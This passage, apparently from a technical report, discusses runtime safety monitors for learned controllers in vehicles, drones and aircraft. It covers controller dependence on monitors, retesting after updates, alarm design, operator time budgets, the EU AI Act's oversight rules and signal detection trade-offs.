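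Nobody appears to have published a replication. Since 2022, researchers have mostly studied related questions, such as how a monitor affects the controller's training and what happens when the machine changes.

### Training the controller on the monitor's interventions

Each intervention shows a mistake the controller made, so interventions are natural training data. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, use them this way with a safety controller that predicts danger and takes over. In the simplest version, they run the learned controller and the safety controller together, record the commands the machine carries out, and train the learned controller to imitate them. They repeat this until the safety controller no longer intervenes or they reach a maximum number of rounds. In a more careful version, they look for safe examples close to what the original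 controller would have done, so that the repair reduces performance less. They report that the method worked in a simulated driving task even when the safety controller had only an approximate model of the car.

This method trains the controller only on dangers that the monitor detects. Suppose the fleet's developers retrain the controller so that it avoids all 48 situations a year that the monitor used to handle, but none of the 12 that ended in a crash. The monitor's coverage would fall from 80 per cent to zero, and there would still be 12 crashes a year. The operator would see fewer alarms, which may affect how closely they watch. In practice, the controller might learn something general, such as driving more slowly, that prevents some of those crashes too. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether training on the monitor's alerts would reduce coverage further.

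Developers can also keep the monitor switched on while the controller learns by trial and error. The controller may then learn little from its mistakes, because the machine never carries them out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls one form of this problem *action aliasing*. In the earlier barrier-function example, a vehicle 20 metres from an obstacle had to brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. If the controller proposes holding speed or accelerating at 2 m/s², the monitor substitutes the same braking command. Both proposals earn the same reward, so the controller can't learn from it that accelerating was worse.

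The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. If the penalty is the square of the correction, it is 2.5² = 6.25 for holding speed and 4.5² = 20.25 for accelerating, so training favors the milder mistake.

### When the controller comes to depend on the monitor

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested such penalties on a simulated drone. The drone had to follow a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted area, so following it perfectly would have broken the rules. The score, out of 250, measured only how closely the drone followed the path. In each row of the table where the filter was on during training, the drone also started every practice flight from a state the filter classified as safe.

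| Training | Score with the filter | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter off, no penalties | 200 | 222 |
| Filter on, correction penalty × 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter on, correction penalty × 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter on, correction penalty × 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter on, correction penalty × 100 | 202 | 202 |

Training with the filter improved the score in filtered flight. With small penalties, however, the controller learned to rely on the corrections and could hardly follow the path without them. Penalties of 10 or more removed the gap between filtered and unfiltered performance on average. Even so, every controller broke the limits without the filter, and none did with it on.

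In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) looked for dependence on the monitor across 880 trained controllers and found it in some tasks but not others. On a simple pendulum task, controllers trained with a monitor did equally well without it. In a simulated two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, controllers trained with a switching monitor docked successfully in 92 per cent of tests with it and 34 per cent without it. When training penalised each intervention, the figures were 73 and 46 per cent. In a three-dimensional version, the penalised controllers succeeded about 90 per cent of the time with or without the monitor.

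The random seed used in training also affected whether a controller became dependent on the monitor. Because two controllers trained by the same procedure can differ in this way, a developer has to test each new version with the monitor on and off.

Some researchers consider reliance on the filter acceptable or even useful. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that a controller unaware of its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions. It argues that training and deploying with the same filter need not reduce the performance the controller can eventually reach. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots train and operate with the same filter so they learn to avoid unnecessary overrides.

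That argument holds only while the same monitor is working. An operator may be able to switch the monitor off, and some monitors stop acting when a sensor fails. A controller that has learned to leave braking to the monitor is then much more dangerous than one that learned to brake for itself. Replacing the monitor with a new version could cause a similar problem, even if the new version is better on its own.

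### What to test again after an update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part. The test has to use the new controller's failures. Crashes recorded with the old controller can't show how well the monitor works with the new one, because an unchanged monitor would get the same result on them as before.

Engineers need about 290 dangerous situations to estimate a coverage of about 75 per cent to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. At five a month, the fleet would take almost five years to encounter that many, and longer if the update made the controller safer. A simulated replay like the one above would be quicker and let engineers compare both versions on the same routes.

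Different monitors also need different checks:

| How the monitor works | Why a new controller may affect it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts danger from a model | The machine may reach situations the model doesn't cover more often | Coverage on the new controller's failures |
| Detects unfamiliar inputs | New training data changes what is familiar to the controller | Whether the detector needs the new data too |
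| Uses a threshold calibrated on past failures | Those failures came from the old controller | The threshold, using new failures |
| Tests a learned safety certificate | The certificate's conditions may no longer hold | The certificate with the new controller |

The certificates that Cao and colleagues monitor are an example of the last row. A retrained controller moves the machine differently, so the certificate's value may start to rise on average even if the machine and its surroundings stay the same.

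A monitor can also fail when the machine changes. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, simulated a small vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten obstacles. Its monitor allowed for a braking distance proportional to the vehicle's mass and inversely proportional to its braking force. They then changed the vehicle without updating the monitor. Collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weaker or the vehicle heavier than the monitor was set for. Correcting those settings eliminated the collisions in their tests without retraining the controller. With weak brakes, the corrected monitor also intervened more often, because the vehicle needed more room to stop. Retraining the controller afterwards made little difference in many cases, which Stolz and colleagues attribute partly to the vehicle's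 simplicity.

They also found that the number of interventions is a poor measure of whether an update went well. When the vehicle was lighter or could accelerate harder, the monitor intervened more often, yet the vehicle reached its goal about as often as before or more often. With the repaired fleet controller, by contrast, the monitor could stop intervening altogether while the vehicles still had 12 crashes a year.

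## What the operator is shown and who acts

A monitor may compute a distance, a score or a probability, but the operator often only sees a light or hears a warning. Designers choose how much of the calculation to show and whether the alarm signals that the operator should act or that the machine is already acting. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), 34 survey respondents described how their systems handle errors and violations. Notifying an operator was the most common answer, at 30 per cent, followed by handing control to the operator at 20 per cent and autonomous action at 16 per cent. Only 3 per cent said the system took control away from the operator.

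### Five ways to show the same danger

Take the earlier case of a fleet vehicle that is approaching an obstacle when its learned controller proposes accelerating. A second later, the vehicle would be 1.4 metres short of the distance it needs to stop. The monitor could present this in several ways:

| Format | What the operator sees | What the operator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Binary alarm | A red light for vehicle 4 | What is wrong, how urgent it is and whether the alarm is true |
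| Graded likelihood | Amber for possible danger, red for probable danger | What is wrong and how urgent it is |
| Continuous margin | "Stopping margin: −1.4 metres" | Whether the distance reading is right |
| Named rule | "Cannot stop before obstacle" | How large the shortfall is and whether the obstacle is real |
| Raw evidence | The camera image and lidar scan | Whether there is any danger at all |

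A margin lets the operator watch a problem develop, but only if they can interpret the number. They can easily understand metres of spare road, but they cannot tell from a reconstruction error of 0.3 how close the vehicle is to a crash.

Probabilities are also easy to misread. In *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), 60 participants used a joystick to steady a simulated swarm of drones while looking for people in the drones' photographs, with help from an imperfect detector. They used the detector more appropriately and scored higher when told how often its alarms and silences were right, or how often it was right overall, than when told what share of threats it detected and what share of harmless cases it passed. An operator also needs the base rate to work out from those shares how likely an alarm is to be true.

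The flight-test monitor shows the pilot a p-value as well as an alert. This is a reason for caution, because a pilot could mistake the p-value for the chance of failure. Feldman and colleagues have not tested how pilots interpret it.

Cao and colleagues write that an alarm from their certificate monitor can serve as evidence against the certificate, a reason to end the run and a signal to retrain using the recorded data. An engineer needs the evidence and the data, but the operator needs to know whether the arm is in danger now, which the alarm does not establish.

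### Naming the rule and explaining the alarm

If an alarm names a rule, the operator knows where to start looking. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into checks on a robot's behaviour, so an alarm could cite a rule that the staff already know. In simulated tasks, the checks intervened at a rate of 0.5 per cent or less and did not reduce the robot's success. However, most of the violation figures came from the safety software's own log, which doesn't include violations the software missed.

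Decision trees can supply a fuller explanation. A decision tree asks a series of simple questions about a situation and reaches a conclusion from the answers. Lukina (2023), in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, a short paper for the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, proposes using such trees to monitor learned controllers. The design has four steps:

1. Software learns a tree that approximates what the controller does.
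2. A monitor uses the tree to look for violations of a safety rule.
3. It reports any violation to a human operator.
4. If people change the safety rule after inspecting a failure, the monitor adapts.

For the fleet, the tree might test whether there is an obstacle in the lane, whether it is less than 25 metres away and whether the speed is at least 10 m/s. If all three are true and the tree predicts that the controller will hold its speed, the operator can read the reason for the alarm from these conditions.

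But that explanation describes the tree, which is only a copy of the controller. If the two agree in 98 per cent of situations, the explanation may be wrong in the other 2 per cent, which could include the most dangerous ones. A larger tree can copy the controller more closely but takes longer to read. Lukina's paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the situation with a tree that sorts states into four categories: safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. In a critical state, the monitor can still keep the risk below a set limit by blocking some actions. In a dangerous state, every available action exceeds the limit, although no violation has happened yet. This distinction would help an operator decide whether to leave the problem to the monitor. The operator can also ask why the monitor has blocked an action. In one example,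 the agent is at position 3 with an object at position 7, and the operator asks why the agent may not keep its speed. The software builds another tree to show how that action would break the safety rule.

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) also includes a margin in its tree, giving each conclusion a predicted safety margin that is negative for a violation. If no margin is negative, the software explains the conclusion whose margin is closest to zero. The method explains failures found in testing, where an engineer has time to read the explanation.

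### Experiments with graded alarms

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) introduced *likelihood alarms*, which use several levels to show how probable a danger is. They compared a four-level alarm with an ordinary one while participants also did a tracking task. According to Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), the graded alarm did not affect tracking, but participants handled the alarms better with it when tracking was difficult. The experiment had only four participants, so it was more a demonstration of the idea than a reliable measurement.

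Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) ran a larger test with 60 participants in a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked a container of the finished product every eight seconds. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 points if they repaired a good container or let a faulty one through.

Half the participants had a binary alarm and half had a graded one. Each system raised 68 alerts in 100 checks. The binary system showed them all in red, while the graded system showed 16 in red and 52 in amber. Fourteen of the 16 red alerts were true. About 30 containers were faulty, so at most about 16 of the 52 amber alerts could have been true. Half of each group could also click a button to inspect the container before deciding.

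| Alert | Without the inspection button | With the inspection button |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, red (68) | Repaired 67% | Inspected 92%, repaired 1% without inspecting |
| Graded, red (16) | Repaired 99% | Inspected 37%, repaired 63% without inspecting |
| Graded, amber (52) | Repaired 31% | Inspected 92%, repaired 1% without inspecting |

Without the button, participants with graded alarms made fewer wrong decisions than those with binary alarms. With it, both groups made far fewer mistakes and grading no longer affected accuracy, though participants with graded alarms still completed more orders. These percentages imply about 54 inspections with the graded system and 63 with the binary one, so grading removed only about one inspection in seven.

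Inspection was unusually easy in this experiment. One click opened a picture that showed 15 marks if the container was good and 16 if it was faulty, so counting them gave a definite answer. An operator who opens a dark camera image from one of the fleet's vehicles may spend much longer on it and still be unsure.

Manzey's laboratory later compared four alarm systems in a similar task without an inspection button. The best was a binary alarm with a strict threshold, which was right 69 per cent of the times it sounded, compared with 43 per cent for a looser binary alarm. The strict alarm missed more faulty containers, but its users acted on every alarm and so let the fewest through overall. A four-level alarm also separated good containers from faulty ones better than the loose binary alarm did, but 10 of its 14 users ignored most of its lowest-level warnings. A strict alarm may therefore work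 as well as one with several levels. This is less certain for the fleet, where dangers are much rarer than faulty containers were in the experiment and a single miss can kill someone.

Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a third alarm level. Twelve student pilots did a tracking task while a traffic display warned them of aircraft that would pass within 3 miles. The middle level covered only the hardest cases, at 3 or 4 miles. With the three-level alarm, pilots responded faster when tracking was easy and more slowly when it was difficult. One would expect the opposite from the 1988 experiment. Some of the difference may be because the middle level showed how close an aircraft would come, not how often such warnings were true.

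### The Collins Aerospace taxiing system

Grades can also control what the machine does. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, presents a taxiing system from the aerospace company Collins Aerospace. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. Around the network, the system does the following:

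1. Three monitors make their own estimates. One uses GPS velocity, one finds the centreline in images with conventional software, and one uses acceleration measurements.
2. A monitor selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. It prefers GPS, uses the image monitor if GPS is missing or less accurate, and falls back on acceleration if neither is available.
3. A contingency manager uses the estimate to predict whether the aircraft could stop safely, then commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT.
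4. A synoptic display gives people an overview of the system.

A fourth monitor checks whether the network's inputs resemble its training data. The system uses the result to decide when the aircraft can recover from a temporary SLOW or HALT.

SLOW shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. The developers generated the monitor selector and contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

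To test the system, the developers deliberately used poorly trained networks on Collins Aerospace's version of a Boeing taxiing platform. One network was trained only on morning images and tested at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. In the runs Cofer presents, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. He gives no failure rates, so the runs show that the design can work but not how often it does.

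The monitors use different methods but exchange information. The image monitor can reset the GPS monitor's position, and the acceleration monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two. An error in the image monitor could therefore spread to both others, so an operator would benefit from seeing which monitor is in use and when it was last reset, as well as the word HALT. Cofer does not describe what an operator should do with the display or report a test with operators.

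### Three ways to divide authority

The designer can let the operator decide, let the machine act unless the operator stops it, or let the machine act and report afterwards. Earlier sections gave an example of each: the flight-test monitor, which only warns; Auto GCAS, which the pilot can interrupt; and the robot arm's protective stop.

These designs differ most when the operator does nothing. In the example month, the fleet's monitor raised 80 alarms, four of them true. Suppose the operator fails to respond one time in ten, as in HSE's planning figure, and otherwise makes the right choice. Suppose also that stopping the vehicle in time always prevents the crash.

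| Who acts | What happens if the operator does nothing | True alarms with no action per month | Needless stops per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator decides | The vehicle continues | 0.4 | 0 |
| The machine acts unless stopped | The vehicle stops | 0 | 7.6 |
| The machine acts and reports | The vehicle has already stopped | 0 | 76 |

Letting the operator cancel the stop can only work as a compromise if the operator has enough time to respond. If the operator never does, all 76 false alarms lead to stops, just as they would with no option to cancel. If the vehicle instead stops only when the operator decides it should, the same lack of time means that it continues after all four true alarms. An operator who is used to false alarms may also cancel a stop that was needed.

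When the machine stops the vehicle and reports the stop, the operator no longer has to respond quickly but still has to review each stop and restart the vehicle. This arrangement works best when stopping is safe and causes little disruption.

Software can also check and override a person's commands. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), the unverified controller is a person driving a one-tenth-scale racing car by remote control. The commands reach the car 250 milliseconds late, which gives the software time to check them and substitute a recovery manoeuvre if they are unsafe.

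### The time budget

An operator can prevent harm only if everything before the manoeuvre finishes early enough:

> detection + notice + diagnosis + decision ≤ time until harm − time the manoeuvre needs

After the monitor detects a problem, the operator needs time to notice the alarm (notice), work out what is wrong (diagnosis) and choose an action (decision). In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, pilots took roughly 7 to 10 seconds on average to respond to traffic conflicts. They were also doing another task, which they had been told to prioritise slightly, so they might respond faster in an emergency. Still, their situation resembles that of an operator busy with one vehicle when another raises an alarm.

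The next table assumes 8 seconds for the operator and compares two cases. In the first, a fleet vehicle is holding 10 m/s when an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead. In the second, an aircraft is taxiing at 10 m/s, 6 metres from the edge of the runway and pointing 1 degree away from the centreline. The aircraft brakes at 2 m/s². The manoeuvre row gives the braking distance as travel time at the original speed.

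| | Vehicle | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Time until harm if nothing changes | 3 s | 34.4 s |
| Less time for the manoeuvre | 1.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Less detection | 1 s | 1 s |
| Less notice | 1 s | 1 s |
| Less diagnosis | 6 s | 6 s |
| Less decision | 1 s | 1 s |
| Time to spare | −7.5 s | 22.9 s |

The operator has plenty of time to save the aircraft but cannot react in time to save the vehicle. A monitor that brakes automatically can stop the vehicle with half a second to spare, because nobody has to notice the problem, diagnose it and decide what to do first.

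An earlier warning would not solve the vehicle's problem. To leave the operator 8 seconds, the monitor would have to detect the danger with the vehicle still 105 metres from the obstacle. The learned controller normally starts braking at 28 metres, so at 105 metres a routine approach looks the same as a dangerous one. The monitor would have to raise an alarm for almost every obstacle.

Slowing the machine down can give the operator more time. If the aircraft is pointing 5 degrees off instead of 1, the operator has only 3.4 seconds after detection, which is not enough. If the monitor immediately slows the aircraft to 5 m/s, the operator has 9.3 seconds. A monitor could therefore slow the aircraft automatically, with a command like Collins's SLOW, and leave the decision about stopping to a person.

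The alarm's format mainly affects how long the operator takes to diagnose the problem. Naming a rule may shorten diagnosis, while showing a long decision tree or an unclear camera image may lengthen it. But even with instant diagnosis, the vehicle's operator would still be 1.5 seconds too late.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Time is one of several things an operator needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if they have all of the following:

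- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does, or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- **Self-control:** they can choose an action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk.

The vehicle's operator may have a stop button and still lack causal power because pressing it comes too late to make a difference. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a choice that only seems to make a difference. The operator lacks epistemic access if the alarm does not indicate what is wrong. Self-control can fail when the work is so dull that nobody could stay focused, as in Sterz and colleagues' example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles.

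Sterz and colleagues hold that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. It follows that an operator who could not have acted in time is not morally responsible for the crash, even if the job description assigns that responsibility. They warn against treating their account as a legal definition.

Design choices can help or hinder oversight. A monitor's alarm directs the operator to particular outputs, which can help the operator understand what the controller is doing. But the operator then tends to review only those outputs, and so is likely to miss any problem the monitor misses. Requiring a written report after every override may make operators more careful, but it may also discourage them from overriding the controller when they should.

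These arguments are conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues say that some links between design choices and the four conditions still need empirical research. They deliberately leave terms such as "sufficient" causal power vague because the standard depends on the situation. For a physical machine, the time budget makes part of that standard precise. A 2025 expert seminar kept the same four conditions. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report on the seminar and add that organisations should measure whether operators detect errors and override them.

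The European Data Protection Supervisor is more doubtful about relying on a handover. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that a system may fail to detect conditions it can't handle, and so never pass control to a person. The paper recommends safeguards that stop or change the system's actions in those conditions. This supports giving a monitor authority to act on its own when the operator would be too slow.

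### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the text that Sterz and colleagues quote, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

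- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

The provider, usually the developer, decides which oversight measures to build in and which to leave to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. In a talk included in Langer and colleagues' report, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg points out that the Act specifies little about technical design.

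The Act therefore doesn't specify whether an alarm should be binary or graded, or set a minimum warning time. Sterz and colleagues criticise the list for mixing concrete demands, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding the system's limits. They expect technical standards and courts to settle what counts as effective. A stop button for the vehicle in the time budget would match the wording of the last item, but the oversight would hardly be effective if the operator could never press it in time. A fixed-wing aircraft in flight would need a fallback controller as well as a button to reach a "safe state".

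The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Under Article 2, Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and civil aircraft. Its requirements apply to them only through the EU's separate vehicle and aviation rules.

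## When alarms save the operator work

The time budget in the previous section applied to a single alarm. Over a whole shift, an operator divides their time between watching the machines and dealing with alarms, and a monitor usually reduces the watching but adds the alarms. In minutes per hour, the oversight burden is:

> burden = watching that remains necessary + alarms per hour × minutes per alarm

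Suppose an operator watches for 40 minutes of every hour. A new monitor cuts the watching to 10 minutes but raises six alarms an hour that take two minutes each to check, so the operator's work falls to 22 minutes an hour. At 15 alarms an hour, the operator would be as busy as before but would spend 30 of those 40 minutes checking alarms. At 20 alarms an hour, the monitor would add ten minutes of work.

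The sum weights all minutes equally, but deciding whether to stop a vehicle is probably more demanding than watching one drive normally, so an operator may find the job harder even when the total is lower.

### How much watching remains

Even with a monitor that detects 95 per cent of dangers, someone would still have to watch nearly all the time to catch nearly all the rest, because nobody knows in advance when the monitor will miss one. An operator who watches a third of the time can catch at most about a third of the missed dangers.

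An operator who constantly watches ten vehicles, one at a time, sees each of them for six minutes an hour. When an obstacle appears three seconds ahead of one vehicle, the operator is probably looking at another. Watching is more useful for slow problems, such as an aircraft drifting towards the edge of a runway.

The saving also depends on how much supervision the fleet had before. Ten vehicles with a safety driver in each use 600 minutes of human attention an hour, while one remote operator for all ten uses at most 60. But the fleet can switch to a remote operator only if it is safe enough without the drivers, including when the monitor misses a problem.

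Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012), in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, used eye tracking to measure how much less operators watch gauges when they have an alarm. In a flight simulation, 65 engineering students had to keep a cursor on target, pump fuel between tanks and watch four engine gauges, which malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. One group had no alarm. The other four had alarms that caught 69, 75, 88 or 94 per cent of the malfunctions.

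Students with the worst alarm, which caught 69 per cent of malfunctions, spent as much of their time looking at the gauges as students with no alarm. Those with the two best alarms looked at the gauges less and at the cursor more. Every group with an alarm detected more malfunctions than the group without one, and by the last ten minutes the four alarm groups did equally well.

These students saw a malfunction about every 38 seconds, so they could soon learn how often their alarm failed. A fleet operator might work for a year without seeing an alarm miss a malfunction, so they would have little basis for deciding how much to watch.

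### Alarms from ten vehicles

The fleet's monitors make 36,000 checks an hour. Assume one dangerous situation per 1,000 vehicle-hours, or one per 100 hours for the whole fleet. With one eight-hour shift a day, that is about half the rate in the earlier examples. The monitors detect 95 per cent of these situations. Each alarm takes the operator two minutes instead of the earlier 90 seconds, to include the time needed to return to the interrupted task.

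| False alarms per check | False alarms per hour | Minutes spent on alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 36 | 72 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.036 | 0.1 | 21% |

At one false alarm per 1,000 checks, one operator can't keep up. An operator who does nothing else can review 30 alarms an hour, so the backlog grows by six an hour and reaches 48 by the end of a shift.

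At one false alarm per 100,000 checks, the operator spends less than a minute an hour on false alarms, but about 97 of every 100 alarms are false. In 100 hours, the monitors make 3.6 million checks and raise 36 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 true ones. The operator gets a true alarm about once every 13 shifts and roughly three false ones every shift. For half the alarms to be true, the monitors could raise at most one false alarm per 3.8 million checks.

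Low credibility therefore doesn't necessarily create a heavy workload. Its main harm may be that operators stop taking alarms seriously, which the next section covers.

Experimenters often describe an alarm by its *reliability*, the share of its judgements that are right. A review of 22 studies by Wickens and Dixon (2007), cited by Onnasch and colleagues, found that people did worse with automation less than about 70 per cent reliable than with none. That figure can't serve as a target for the fleet, because even a monitor with one false alarm per 1,000 checks, which is right about 99.9 per cent of the time, creates 72 minutes of work an hour.

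### When false alarms come in clusters

The calculation treats errors in successive checks as independent. In practice, the cause of a false alarm often lasts for several checks. If low sun dazzles a sensor for 20 seconds, a monitor that checks every second may report danger 20 times in a row.

If the display combines each run of 20 into a single alarm, the 36 false alarms an hour become 1.8, and the operator's work falls from 72 minutes to less than four. Credibility rises from 0.03 to 0.5 per cent. Counting each run once is also fairer, because the calculation already counts each real danger once, however many checks detect it.

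Even when the average rate of false alarms is acceptable, the operator can also be overwhelmed if they cluster. All ten vehicles use the same monitor design, so one rainstorm may set off alarms from all of them. At one false alarm per 100,000 checks, the operator can expect about 58 in 20 shifts. If all 58 arrive during a single hour of heavy rain, the operator has almost two hours of work to do in that hour. Real dangers are probably more common then too.

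Fleet managers should therefore look at the busiest hours as well as the average. The whole-run limits described earlier may not help in those hours, because they apply only while the monitor's assumptions hold.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A monitor can raise fewer false alarms because it is better at recognising danger or because it waits for stronger evidence. *Signal detection theory* distinguishes a detector's *sensitivity*, how well it tells danger from safety, from its *threshold*, how much evidence it needs before raising an alarm. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that the theory applies equally to a person, a machine or the two together.

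In the simplest version, the monitor gives each situation a score. Scores for safe situations follow a bell curve, and scores for dangerous ones follow the same curve further to the right. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. If *c* is the threshold, measured from the peak for safe situations, then:

> share of dangers detected = Φ(*d′* − *c*)
>
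> share of safe checks with a false alarm = Φ(−*c*)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

A monitor that detects 95 per cent of dangers with one false alarm per 1,000 checks has a *d′* of about 4.7 and a threshold of about 3.1. Raising the threshold to 4.3 would cut false alarms to one per 100,000 checks, but the monitor would then detect only 68 per cent of dangers. Detecting 95 per cent with that few false alarms would require a better monitor, with a *d′* of about 5.9. The rows of the alarm table therefore describe different monitors, not one monitor at different thresholds.

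Real scores may not follow bell curves this far from the peak, so these figures illustrate the trade-off more than they predict it. The theory also treats every situation as either dangerous or safe. Parasuraman and colleagues' fuzzy version allows for cases in between, such as a vehicle that will stop a few centimetres short of an obstacle.

According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best threshold for a detector depends on its sensitivity, the base rate, and the costs and benefits of the possible outcomes. If correct decisions cost nothing, the detector should raise an alarm when a score is at least *β* times as likely in danger as in safety, where:

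> *β* = (safe checks ÷ dangerous checks) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The fleet has one danger in 3.6 million checks. If a miss is as bad as 120,000 false alarms, *β* is 30. For the monitor with a *d′* of 4.7, the threshold is then about 3.1, which produces one false alarm per 1,000 checks. A designer who followed the formula would give the operator 36 false alarms an hour.

### The best threshold for the monitor and operator together

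The formula assumes that someone deals with every alarm. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) instead models the operator and the automated monitor as two noisy detectors whose information partly overlaps. When the monitor raises an alarm, the operator may examine the data and confirm or reject the alarm.

Designers usually choose the alarm threshold that works best for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods show that a different threshold works best for the monitor and operator together, because their joint performance depends heavily on how the operator responds. They conclude that adjusting the threshold to the operator's workload can greatly improve this performance.

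The next table applies this to the monitor with a *d′* of 4.7. The operator has 15 minutes an hour for alarms, enough to check 7.5 of them, and chooses which to check at random if there are more. The operator judges every checked alarm correctly and in time.

| False alarms per check | Alarms per hour | Dangers the monitor detects | Alarms the operator can check | Dangers detected and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
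| 1 in 1,000 | 36 | 95% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 in 4,800 | 7.5 | 89% | 100% | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.36 | 68% | 100% | 68% |

The monitor and operator do best together when the monitor raises exactly as many alarms as the operator can check. The threshold that is best for the monitor alone gives the worst joint result. If the operator had only five minutes an hour to check alarms, the best setting would be about one false alarm per 14,400 checks, and the monitor and operator would together handle 82 per cent of dangers.

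An experiment with pilots supports a lower alert threshold. Wickens and Colcombe tested two settings of a traffic alert, each with 20 errors in 80 events. The alert missed 10 conflicts and raised 10 false alarms at the neutral setting, and missed 4 and raised 16 at the lower threshold. Pilots were more accurate and did their tracking task better with the lower threshold. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that misses are harmful enough to justify extra false alarms.

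However, 46 of the 80 events were real conflicts, so 72 per cent of alerts were true even at the lower threshold. When danger is rare, a small reduction in misses can bring a very large number of false alarms. For the monitor with a *d′* of 4.7, raising detection from 85 to 95 per cent multiplies false alarms by ten.

### Combining an alarm with the operator's own judgement

An operator who looks at the camera image after an alarm also has to decide how much evidence is enough. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best strategy uses two thresholds, a lower one when the alarm sounds and a higher one when it is silent.

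In the fleet, the odds of danger in any one check are 1 to 3.6 million before the monitor reports its result. If the monitor detects 95 per cent of dangers and gives one false alarm per 100,000 checks, an alarm raises the odds to about 1 to 38, and silence lowers them to about 1 to 72 million. An unclear shape on the road may therefore be reason enough to stop the vehicle after an alarm, but usually isn't without one.

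People often combine an aid's judgement with their own badly. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, gave participants an aid with a *d′* of 3, which can be right about 93 per cent of the time. The aid also showed how certain it was. Participants using the aid did little better than the least efficient methods of combining two judgements would predict, while pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently. McCarley attributes the result to participants disregarding the aid.

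In Meyer and Ballas's *Two-detector signal detection analysis of learning to use alarms*, participants read a gauge and decided whether a simulated system was working. Some also had an alarm as sensitive as they were. Their responses were always less cautious than was optimal. A designer who assumes that the operator will use the alarm perfectly will therefore overestimate its value.

### When the operator and the monitor use the same information

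Checking an alarm is worth more if the operator has evidence that the monitor lacks. When two detectors are equally sensitive and someone combines their evidence perfectly, the joint sensitivity is:

> combined *d′* = *d′* × √(2 ÷ (1 + *ρ*))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two detectors' errors. If each detector has a *d′* of 1.5, the two together reach 2.1 when their errors are independent and 1.7 when the correlation is 0.5. At a correlation of 1, they do no better together than one detector alone.

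Elvers and Elrif (1997) tested this with people, who looked for abnormal states in a system with the help of an automatic alarm while also doing an easy or difficult tracking task. The participant and the alarm received independent, partly independent or fully dependent information. The more their information overlapped, the worse they did together at telling normal states from abnormal ones. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially with more overlap, which is probably usual outside the laboratory.

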